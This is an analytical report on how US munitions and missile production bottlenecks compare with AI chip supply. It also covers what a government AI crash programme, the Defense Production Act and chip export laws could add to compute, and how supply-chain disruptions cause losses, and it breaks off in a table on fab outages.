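| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. Its operator, General Dynamics, bought existing machines designed for the M107, a shell from 1958, and tried to adapt them to the slightly longer and heavier M795. Army officials accepted the risk because they expected this to be faster than buying new machines. By March 2026 the plant had not made any parts that met the specification.

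The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. With the 71,000 planned at the other three plants, that would bring the monthly total to 100,000, about three years late. General Dynamics is paying to finish the work at Mesquite.

Loading capacity is growing faster than the supply of steel bodies. The Army expects to be able to load and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, but the supply of steel bodies by then will probably be between 71,000 and 91,000 a month, so a third to a half of the loading capacity would stand idle. The U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* describes a new loading plant in Kansas that will handle 12,000 rounds a month after an Army investment of $36 million. Mesquite cost the Army about five times as much for each round of planned monthly capacity.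 Similarly, packaging capacity for AI chips is growing faster than wafer capacity, partly because it is cheaper to build.

Steel bodies may not be the only constraint. The four plants made about 46,000 bodies in March, 10,000 more than the number of finished rounds. Some of the extra bodies may have been on their way to the loading plants, but the Army had also missed its loading target.

Explosives and propellants were an earlier worry. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reported an Army official's concern in May 2024 about how long it took to start producing them. Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reported that in 2025 the Army's spokesman still blamed supply chains and raw materials for the delay in reaching the production goal. These shortages may have eased since, or the lack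 of steel bodies may be hiding them. If Mesquite had worked as planned, the Army would have needed explosive and propellant for 30,000 more rounds a month.

European countries expanded shell production at the same time. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and its members delivered about half of them on time. The European Commission, which gave manufacturers about €500 million in subsidies, put Europe's capacity at a million shells a year (about 83,000 a month) in January 2024 and aimed for two million (about 167,000 a month) by the end of 2025. Both figures are much higher than the American 36,000 a month, but they measure what the plants could make, while the American figure is actual output.

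### Why some missile lines could grow

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, shows how slowly an idle production line restarts. The United States sent more than 3,000 of them to Ukraine but had not bought one for itself in 18 years. Officials signed a $624 million contract in May 2022, within weeks of receiving the money. But some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired, and rocket motors were scarce. The manufacturer had hoped to resume production in 2023, but as of late 2025 the first deliveries were expected no earlier than mid-2026, four years after the order.

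Foreign customers had restarted the Stinger line seven times before 2022, but this did little to keep its suppliers in business, because the customers often provided the old components themselves.

Loidolt compares the Stinger with the Javelin anti-tank missile, the GMLRS artillery rocket and the PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system. Money and contracts for all four arrived quickly after the invasion, but output grew at very different rates.

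| Missile | First used | US purchases before 2022 | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1981 | none for 18 years | stagnated |
| Javelin | 1996 | few; the line was barely active | +14% |
| GMLRS | 2005 | over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, with foreign partners | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2015 | over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | more than +100% |

Loidolt concludes that earlier orders explain the growth during the crisis. Regular orders kept suppliers working and gave managers time to find scarce parts. The GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime supply of a custom chip and was already preparing a second source of rocket motors. The PAC-3 programme had started a factory expansion in 2019 and finished it in late 2022.

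Age may also explain the differences in growth. The newer the missile, the more its output grew, perhaps because its parts were still on the market. Four missiles are too few to separate the two explanations, and Loidolt acknowledges that they are not a random sample. But age alone can't determine growth, because output of the much older 155 mm shell more than doubled.

Sole suppliers made the delays worse. Loidolt cites a 2010s study of 35 important munitions that found 98% of the critical components made by suppliers' own suppliers came from a single or sole source. Many missiles also depend on the same few makers of solid rocket motors, which have almost no civilian customers. Javelin production stayed low partly because its motor supplier couldn't keep up.

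### Missiles after the Iran war

The first phase of the war with Iran lasted 39 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the US stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 to 1,030 by the April ceasefire, according to AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026). More fighting in July left fewer than 827. The real numbers are secret, but *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) reports that three people familiar with Pentagon data said the estimates were close to the government's own.

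The April shortfall was therefore about 1,300 interceptors. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis from May, puts production at about 650 a year, with half going to allies. If the United States used none of its 325 a year, refilling would take:

1,300 ÷ 325 = 4 years

Park estimates a slightly shorter time, three years or more, because output should rise. The Army has requested 3,203 Patriot interceptors in its 2027 budget and expects the first in May 2029. At the present rate, 975 interceptors would arrive in the three years before then, and the new order could supply the remaining 325 within months. The July fighting reduced the stock by at least another 200, which is more than seven months of US deliveries.

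The fastest way for the United States to shorten the wait is to divert deliveries from allies. If it took every new Patriot, it could replace the April shortfall in two years instead of four, but its allies would receive none. It has already moved its own orders for THAAD, another interceptor, ahead of some allied orders. Japan may also have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles. In October the International Institute for Strategic Studies still expected refilling to take three years or more and allies to compete for limited deliveries into the late 2020s, according to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026).

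Much of the delay comes before the first missile arrives. Park divides it into three periods, using the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, as an example:

| Period | Time for the 2027 JASSM order |
|---|---|
| From the start of the budget year to a signed contract | 6 months |
| From contract to first delivery | 36 months |
| From first delivery to last | 11 months |

So the first missile would arrive three and a half years after the budget year began, and the last almost a year after that. Faster contracting could save a few months at most, because most of the time passes between the contract and the first delivery, while suppliers make the parts and the manufacturer works through earlier orders.

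Earlier orders made a large difference here too. The United States fired over 1,000 Tomahawks and over 1,100 JASSMs at Iran. It had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the previous decade, and refilling that stock will take until late 2030. It had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year, and Park expects that stock to return to its pre-war level within several months to a year. The losses were almost the same size, so the difference in refill time comes mostly from purchases made long before the war.

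### What multi-year orders changed

Missile makers had good reason not to build spare capacity. The US government is their main customer, and its purchases rise in wartime and collapse afterwards. A company that expands for one year's emergency budget may have an idle factory a few years later. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* argues that companies will build more capacity only if the government pays for it directly or offers steadier demand than a series of emergency budgets can provide.

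The government agreed to multi-year purchases of Javelins in 2023 and GMLRS rockets in 2024, and in 2026 it did the same for Patriot interceptors. In January it signed a framework agreement with Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 MSE, and in April it added a one-year contract worth $4.7 billion. In July it extended the contract to seven years and raised its value to up to $58.6 billion. At the price of $3.9 million per interceptor given by Small Wars Journal, the full amount would buy about 15,000, more than ten times the April shortfall.

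Lockheed Martin (2026) plans to triple its production capacity for these interceptors by the end of 2030 and to add about 650 jobs at its plant in Arkansas. It is also investing $8–9 billion in more than 20 US facilities through 2030. In April, Lockheed Martin (2026) said it had spent about $2 billion to speed up munitions production since Donald Trump's first term. The two sums don't cover exactly the same things, but they suggest the long order made the company willing to invest much more.

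There were other pressures, however. In January, Trump signed an order against contractors that performed badly while paying out profits to shareholders, and the war made future demand more certain. The money is not fully secure. Company executives say Congress has to approve it before they can invest more heavily in parts and factories, according to Military Times' *US strikes $58.6 billion Patriot missile deal amid rising stockpile concerns* (2026).

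Multi-year orders also take years to raise output. The 2023 agreement for Javelin missiles covered up to $7 billion of them over three years, but production in 2024 was only 14% higher than in 2022. Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst and retired Marine colonel, said in July 2026 that the missiles then arriving were ones the government had funded in 2023, according to Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

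### Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Of the problems with refilling weapons stocks, dependence on sole suppliers applies most directly to AI chips. ASML and TSMC are the obvious examples, but many of the missile programmes' problems began further down the supply chain, with parts that the final manufacturer didn't make or buy directly. The glass fibre in circuit boards is a similar risk. HBM resembles the rocket motors, because competing products all need it and only a few companies make it. If every chip designer expanded at once, they would mostly bid against each other for the same memory.

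Another lesson is to order the inputs that take longest to get before anyone needs them. Chip companies can do this more cheaply than the Pentagon, because they will probably use the parts anyway. Credible orders matter in both industries. For AI chips, they would probably help most with smaller suppliers, such as board and laminate makers, which have less money to risk on a boom that may end.

The Mesquite plant held its opening ceremony in 2024, and two years later it had produced nothing usable. New chip packaging plants could face similar delays. Some forecasts of chip packaging for 2027 and 2028 count on factories and companies that have never done this work on a large scale. It would be prudent to discount those forecasts until the plants have made parts that pass their customers' tests.

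Other lessons don't apply to chips, because missile plants can often add shifts, which fabs can't do. Park estimates that existing equipment could produce at most 2,000 Patriots a year, three times the present rate, although hiring workers and finding parts would take time. But unlike the maker of the Stinger, chipmakers don't have to find retired workers or redesign obsolete parts to make more of their current chips, so they are much more like the makers of the PAC-3 or the JASSM.

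The refill formula also works differently for chips. Because chips keep working for years, unlike missiles, which are used up when fired, refilling competes mainly with the growth that buyers had planned. Suppose a disaster destroyed 10 million H100e, about half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, while the industry was adding 33 million a year. If buyers put off their growth plans, the factories would replace the loss in less than four months. If buyers kept to their plans and the factories could make only 10% more than planned, the surplus would be 3.3 million in the first year, and refilling at that rate would take about three years.

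But planned additions have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a 10% surplus would grow to about 8 million in the second year. The gap would then close after a little under two years. That requires the factories to stay 10% ahead of a plan that already uses nearly all their capacity.

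## What a government crash programme could add

A crash programme is a government-led effort to reach a goal as fast as possible, with first claim on money, materials and people. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation to Congress.

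A government crash programme could give an AI project more compute by concentrating existing chips or expanding production. Concentration would move chips from many owners and uses to a single project. It wouldn't increase the total number of chips, but a government could do it within weeks or months. Expansion would have to wait for new fabs, memory lines and power supplies, like any other increase in capacity.

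### Epoch AI's estimate

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI in July 2025, estimates what a US programme could achieve. It assumes that the government would start the programme, combine private compute and raise spending to a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA spending peaked at about 0.8% during Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion.

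They concluded that the programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 3, the largest model at the time by their estimate.

The main calculation multiplies seven factors:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | Apollo's share of GDP |
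| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | The rest covers other costs |
| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year |
| Computing power per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | The H100, using 16-bit numbers |
| Length of the run | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds | 100 days |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Chips reach 40% of their peak speed |
| Lower precision | 2 | 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast |

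The product is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the Manhattan Project's budget it would be half that.

Berg and Ho checked the result by a second route. They projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and found that the United States would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. In their account, these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That looks too high. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the result is:

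27 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹

To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at 64% of their peak speed, or for 160 days. The error doesn't affect the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which matches the corrected result.

By one estimate, the programme would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years (ln 500 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 4.5). Counting from Grok 3's release in February 2025, the trend would reach that scale in the second half of 2029, a little over a year and a half after the programme would.

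Almost none of this lead comes from making more chips. The second route extends Nvidia's sales trend, and Berg and Ho note that the Apollo-sized budget is about what American companies would have spent anyway. Most of the 27 million H100e would therefore exist without a programme. By their estimate, consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which accounts for about a year of the lead. The rest appears to come from using an unusually large share of that compute for one training run.

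### Spending and chip supply since the estimate

Private spending has since passed the assumed government budget of $244 billion a year. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, almost four times the Apollo programme's share. Adding the government budget would raise the total by about a quarter.

The extra money would produce few extra chips while factories are full. Suppose private buyers have $1,000 billion to spend, the government adds $244 billion and output can't rise. If everyone spends their whole budget, prices go up by 24%. The government gets 244 ÷ 1,244, or about 20%, of the chips, and private buyers get 20% fewer than before. Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out these price effects. In practice, the government might get less than 20% at first, because many buyers have already booked their chips.

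Supply, however, has grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. If the world's stock of AI chips reaches about 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and the United States holds its usual 72%, American sites will have about 38 million. Allowing one or two quarters for installation, between 23 and 30 million of these would be running by then, which is roughly the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. One reason for the difference is that they counted only Nvidia's hardware and left out Google's TPUs.

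A single company may come close to the programme's size by itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, in data centres with 1.9 GW of power. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, its compute at the end of 2027 would be:

1.7 million × (12 ÷ 1.9) × 1.4² ≈ 21 million H100e

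This is more than three-quarters of the compute estimated for an entire national project. OpenAI may miss its forecast, and it would need much of this compute to serve customers and run experiments. Still, the figures suggest that a government would contribute more by deciding who uses chips than by paying for them.

Two other problems from the original analysis remain. A government is most likely to start a crash programme during a crisis, and Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could stop Nvidia from supplying the chips. The programme would then have only the chips already delivered. They also warn that a model 500 times larger than any before it requires a series of smaller trial runs, which take time however many chips are available.

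### Power for a single site

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. They thought the country could supply this because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also expand a site such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and draw the remaining power from nearby plants.

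The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low. On the same figures, H100 servers with 27 million chips would draw about 38 GW at full load. The estimate is lower partly because it assumes that newer chips are more efficient, which is reasonable. But it also assumes 40% utilisation, and the result makes sense only if power was scaled down in proportion. A chip that does 40% of its peak arithmetic draws much more than 40% of its peak power, because its memory and network connections keep working.

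As a check, 27 million H100e would need about 30 GW at the end-2025 ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's data centres. Efficiency gains of 40% a year for two years would reduce this to about 15 GW, which is still twice the original figure and well above the 8.8 GW of new gas capacity.

| | Planned capacity | Extra needed for 7.4 GW, as a share of the state's generation | Extra needed for 15 GW |
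|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 3.4 GW | about 3% | about 7% |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 4.5 GW | 6% | about 22% |

The shares are calculated from the capacities that Berg and Ho give. Texas might manage the larger amount, but taking a fifth of Pennsylvania's generating capacity would be drastic.

The need for new electricity matters mainly if the programme uses one giant campus, a scenario chosen as the hardest case. Chips that private companies have installed already have power, so a programme that linked existing data centres would need far less new electricity, though it would have to split the training run between distant sites.

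### What concentration alone could yield

About 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, if installation takes one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute. Perhaps only half of that, or 15% of the world total, went to their own frontier AI laboratories. The two companies used much of the other half to serve Google's cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements for users.

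These are tentative estimates, but they give a rough idea of how much a government could gain without a single new chip.

| Compute in one project, end of 2025 | H100e | Compared with OpenAI | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1.7 million | 1 | – |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | under 4 million | up to 2.4 times | up to 7 months |
| The same, with Google's and Meta's laboratories | about 6 million | up to 3.8 times | up to 11 months |
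| All AI compute in the United States | about 11.5 million | 6.8 times | 17 months |

The last column assumes that a leading laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The last row applies the usual 72% American share to the 16 million. The four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expected from consolidation falls between the last two rows.

A government wouldn't necessarily have to seize the chips. At the April 2026 contract price of about $2.40 an hour for an H100, renting 11.5 million H100e for a year would cost:

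11.5 million × $2.40 × 8,760 hours ≈ $242 billion

This happens to be almost exactly the Apollo-sized budget. A 100-day run would cost about $66 billion. These figures are a minimum, because a customer that tried to rent everything would push the price far above $2.40. Companies have already made smaller deals of this kind. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of xAI's larger second site.

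Taking all American compute would also shut down a large part of the digital economy, including the AI services that companies now use for programming and customer support. Merging the leading laboratories would do less damage, since they partly duplicate each other's research, but they would still have to serve their customers or turn them away. The laboratories also use different hardware. Much of Anthropic's compute is Amazon's Trainium, Google's is mostly TPUs, and OpenAI's is mostly Nvidia GPUs. Software written for one type of chip needs a lot of work to run well on another, so pooled chips would be easier to use for running many copies of a model than for training one very large model.

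The possible gain also shrinks as the industry becomes more concentrated. If a project already has a share s of all compute, taking over the rest multiplies its compute by:

1/s

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's, a 20% share becomes about 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. The most that a merger of the two could gain by gathering all the world's AI compute would then fall from 5 times to 2.5 and later to about 1.2. Concentrating existing compute can therefore help a programme most if it starts soon. A programme that starts in 2030 may depend much more on expanding the supply, which takes years.

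### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which the government used to order ventilators in 2020, would give a crash programme three main tools. The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises them.

The government can put a **priority rating** on an order, which requires the company to accept it and fill it before others. The company then passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The President has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably pass this test in 2026. The Manhattan Project used a similar rating, AAA, to get its materials first.

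**Purchase commitments.** The Defense Production Act lets the government promise to buy goods that a factory doesn't make yet, and offer loans and subsidies, to expand production. This addresses companies' reluctance to build for a boom that may end. But purchases, commitments and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortfall normally need an act of Congress. The President can waive some of the requirements, and President Trump has done so to support oil production and refining, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

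**Voluntary agreements** let companies cooperate under government supervision in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. For AI chips, such an agreement could let cloud companies compare their forecasts and find tenants that more than one of them has counted, which TSMC can't easily do alone. The agreement could also let laboratories share compute.

Even voluntary agreements take time to prepare. In June 2026 Trump authorised them for munitions makers after the war with Iran drew attention to American weapons stockpiles. The responsible Pentagon official had been working on the plan since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reports nine months of preparation.

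Money is a tighter limit than legal authority. The fund that pays for purchases and subsidies under the Defense Production Act (DPA) can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next, about 1% of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. Congress can appropriate more, but it has provided only about $13 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for 2027, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service names are chemicals, raw materials and munitions. An Apollo-sized programme would cost eight times that request every year, so it would need its own law.

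### A law close to its expiry date

Most of the DPA's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and lately Congress has renewed them for only a few months at a time.

| Extension passed | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The dates come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* and from the bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The President signed that bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

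The September law, which is mainly a temporary budget, also bars the Pentagon from using its funds to start making new products or to raise production above the 2026 rate until the law expires. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing in early December for another temporary budget, to last until 31 March. The DPA would need its own clause in that law, as it did in September.

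If the law lapsed, the government would keep the power to set up voluntary agreements but lose the powers to issue priority ratings and make purchase commitments. A company deciding whether to spend three years building a factory may not give much weight to a promise made under a law that expires in days or weeks.

Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031 and raise the fund's limit to $2 billion. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. But the bill would allow priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. The President would probably declare an emergency after a war or blockade anyway, but could use the ratings after an AI breakthrough only by first treating the breakthrough itself as an emergency.

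### Why a priority rating adds no chips

Suppose a factory makes 100 chips a week and has 1,000 on order. The government then orders 300. Without a rating, the government's chips arrive in weeks 11 to 13. With a rating, they arrive in weeks 1 to 3, and the 1,000 chips already on order each arrive three weeks later than they would have.

The factory makes 1,300 chips in 13 weeks either way. The government receives 300 chips ten weeks earlier, a gain of 3,000 chip-weeks. The other customers receive 1,000 chips three weeks later and lose the same amount.

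A rating can still increase working compute if it moves a part that would otherwise sit unused. Suppose one data centre has chips and a building but no transformer, while a second has received a transformer a year before its building will be ready. Moving the transformer would let the first site start running without delaying the second, as long as a replacement arrives in time. There may be many such cases, given how much compute was sold but not yet running at the end of 2025. Ratings for transformers, turbines and cooling equipment could therefore increase total working compute more than ratings for chips.

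Badly chosen ratings can also reduce output. If a factory has to stop making one product to make another, it loses production during the changeover. And if too many orders receive the highest rating, the factory can no longer use the rating to decide what to make first.

### How far US law reaches into Taiwan

The DPA binds companies in the United States, but TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The government could order Nvidia, an American company, to sell its next chips to the programme. The programme would then get chips before Nvidia's other customers, but TSMC wouldn't have to make Nvidia's chips any sooner.

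A US government order could cover TSMC's factories in Arizona. But their wafers still need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, and packaging, which TSMC does mainly in Taiwan, so an order that covered only the wafers would produce unfinished chips. The government could also give the Arizona factories priority for tools from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. If those tools would otherwise have gone to a Taiwanese factory that was ready sooner, the world would have fewer chips for a time.

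The United States has more power to block sales than to order production. Because TSMC depends on American technology, US export rules can bar it from supplying particular customers, as they did with Huawei. Washington could use the same power to free capacity by cutting off other buyers, and American chip designers would probably buy the freed capacity.

The United States would need the agreement of TSMC or Taiwan's government to make TSMC expand faster or change its priorities. It has considerable leverage over both, since TSMC's largest customers are American and Taiwan relies on American weapons. But in a war, Taiwan's own needs for power, labour and shipping would come first.

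### Europe's crisis powers

The European Union has a narrower law of the same kind, the Chips Act, which has been in force since September 2023. It allows the Council of member states to declare a semiconductor crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Council can do this only when serious disruption causes significant shortages that prevent critical sectors, such as energy, health or defence, from getting or repairing essential products. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

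The Commission can then demand information about stocks and production, buy chips jointly for member states that ask it to, and issue priority-rated orders. These orders override a factory's other contracts, but they bind only factories with a special status under the Act and companies that agreed to accept them when they took public money. ASML would be bound only if it had agreed to this.

These powers suit a shortage of ordinary chips for cars or hospitals better than a race for AI compute. Europe has almost no production of leading AI chips to redirect. TSMC's joint-venture factory in Dresden, for example, is designed for older processes. A shortage of AI chips would count as a crisis only if it stopped critical sectors from working, so a breakthrough that just raised demand for compute would probably not qualify.

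### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal by Senator Jim Banks, would give American buyers first claim on AI chips in peacetime. It was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

Before selling advanced chips to a "country of concern" such as China, a company would have to certify that US customers had been offered them first and that no US orders were waiting. It would also have to certify that the sale wouldn't reduce production capacity for US buyers or give foreign buyers better terms.

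Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American laboratories were short of compute and should get chips before foreign competitors. MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2025 that "everything's sold out".

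Opponents considered the bill protectionist. *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that it would distort supply chains and weaken American chip companies abroad. The article cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found earlier export controls had cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. Nvidia said the bill was trying to "solve a problem that does not exist".

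Nvidia's objection is hard to reconcile with Huang's remark. If everything is sold out, a chip for a Chinese buyer uses capacity that an American buyer would have paid for. The loss in market value is a better argument, but it measures investors' expectations about profits. A company that loses a foreign customer can sell to an American one while American buyers are waiting, but in a slump it would lose the sale.

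While chips are sold out, no seller can certify that there is no backlog of American orders, so the bill's right of first refusal would work as a complete ban on sales to the countries concerned.

Giving Americans weak export models such as the H20 would probably add little compute. The HBM and packaging that go into those chips are more valuable, because they could be used to make better models. H20s were about 30% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in early 2025. If each H20 took as much HBM and packaging as any other Nvidia chip, redirecting these inputs could have raised output of the better models by up to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The true figure would be lower, because the better models need more memory and larger packages. The switch would also take about 16 weeks, or longer if wafers were short.

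### Is chip policy too slow to matter?

Some critics argue that policies about who makes or owns chips will come too late if AI advances quickly. Because fabs take years to build, the chips available at the decisive moment will come from factories that already exist or are under construction. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later.

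The critics also expect chip policy to matter little if AI advances slowly, because other countries would have time to build their own industries and the largest gains would go to the countries that used AI best, wherever the chips were made. Chips would tend to go to the buyers who could earn the most from them, so an export ban would work like a tax, raising the price without stopping the trade. They also worry that fighting over chips makes it harder for countries to cooperate on safety.

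Supporters of chip controls reply that AI progress may be neither very fast nor very slow. If the most important advances come in five or ten years, factories approved now will be running, but China may still be behind in advanced chipmaking. They also argue that chips are easier to control than ordinary commodities because so few companies can make them. Evidence on smuggling partly supports each side. Smuggled chips may have provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, but the country still had only a small fraction of America's total.

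Who owns the chips also matters if AI advances quickly. A country with ten times as much compute as its rival can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model, even if both have access to the same software.

The critics' argument is strongest against building new fabs in response to a shock that has already happened, and much weaker against changing who uses existing chips.

| Measure | Approximate time to first effect |
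|---|---|
| Pooling or renting existing compute | weeks to months |
| Priority rating for finished chips | weeks |
| Ban on chip exports | immediate for deliveries, about two years for the models that buyers train |
| Packaging lines in existing cleanrooms | about 12 months |
| New fab for an existing process | 2–3 years for the first wafers |
| Ban on exports of chipmaking machines | about five years for the models that buyers train |

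The times for export bans are estimates by supporters of the controls and are rougher than the others.

A long delay reduces the value of a measure without making it worthless, because nobody knows when the decisive moment will come. Suppose there is a chance h each year that it arrives. The chance that a measure with a delay of L years is ready in time is then:

(1 − h)ᴸ

If h is 20%, a packaging line that takes one year has an 80% chance of being ready, a fab that takes three years has a 51% chance, and a measure that takes five years has a 33% chance. If h is 50%, the fab's chance falls to about 13%. People who expect very rapid progress therefore have good reason to concentrate on existing compute, while those who are less sure can also justify paying for new factories.

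## What happens when a region or an input is cut off

A crash programme can redirect chips only while factories keep making them. A war, blockade, earthquake or fire can stop the factories, and the damage then depends on how long buyers can manage without new chips.

### Time to survive and time to recover

Time to survive is how long a buyer can go on after losing a supplier, and time to recover is how long that supply takes to return. Stocks and second suppliers lengthen the first, while spare machines and fast repairs shorten the second. If the buyer can hold out until the supplier recovers, it loses no output. Otherwise:

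lost output = (time to recover − time to survive) × normal output rate

Suppose a company builds 1,000 cars a day, each worth $30,000, and every car needs one small power-supply chip. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) mentions such a chip that sells for about 6 cents. The company has enough chips for 15 days when a fire stops the only plant that makes them, and the plant needs 60 days to recover. The company then goes 45 days without chips and can't build 45,000 cars worth $1.35 billion, because it lacks $2,700 worth of chips. If the chip's price had instead risen a hundredfold, each car would have cost about $6 more to build.

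The company's real loss would be smaller than $1.35 billion, since it would save on other materials and could build some of the cars later. But the example shows why spending on a part is a poor guide to its importance. David Simchi-Levi, an MIT professor who developed these two measures, applied them at Ford and found that the company bought little from many of the suppliers that could do the most damage.

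### Why the loss exceeds the input's price

Economists usually estimate the effect of a shortage with equilibrium models, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand. In these models, a scarce chip becomes more expensive, it goes to its most valuable uses, and other producers expand. Elliott and Jackson argue that this describes the long run. In the first weeks and months, contracts fix many prices, new suppliers aren't ready, and workers stand idle in factories that lack one part.

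Their model gives a different loss for each case:

short-run loss ≤ share of the input lost × value of all final goods that need it

long-run loss ≈ share of the input lost × spending on the input

Integrated circuits are a market of about $500 billion, and they go into about $5 trillion of final goods. By one estimate, losing 5% of the supply costs about $250 billion in the short run but only $25 billion in the long run.

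The short-run figure is an upper limit on the loss. Output falls by that much if all producers of a good need the same input and the shock hits every source of it. The loss is smaller if some producers have another supplier or use a different technology. In the medium run, supply is still short, but prices have begun to shift it to the most valuable uses.

Products with more inputs are also more fragile. When each input has a small, independent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails rises almost in proportion to the number of inputs. If a product has 20 irreplaceable inputs, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year is about 10%.

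Elliott and Jackson cite a study by Carvalho and colleagues, who estimated that the 2011 earthquake in Japan reduced the country's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. The disaster area itself accounted for less than 0.1 points of that. Most of the loss therefore came from firms elsewhere that had lost suppliers or customers, and it faded slowly over the following year.

### Earthquakes and a factory fire

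Chip factories have stopped suddenly several times, and the companies usually announced the restart dates. Few published how much output they lost, but the dates allow a rough estimate. If a plant stops completely and then recovers at a steady rate, it loses all its normal output during the stoppage and half during the recovery.

| Event | Complete stop | Time until back to normal | Estimated output lost |
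|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Taiwan earthquake, Hsinchu fabs | several days | about 2 weeks | a week or more |
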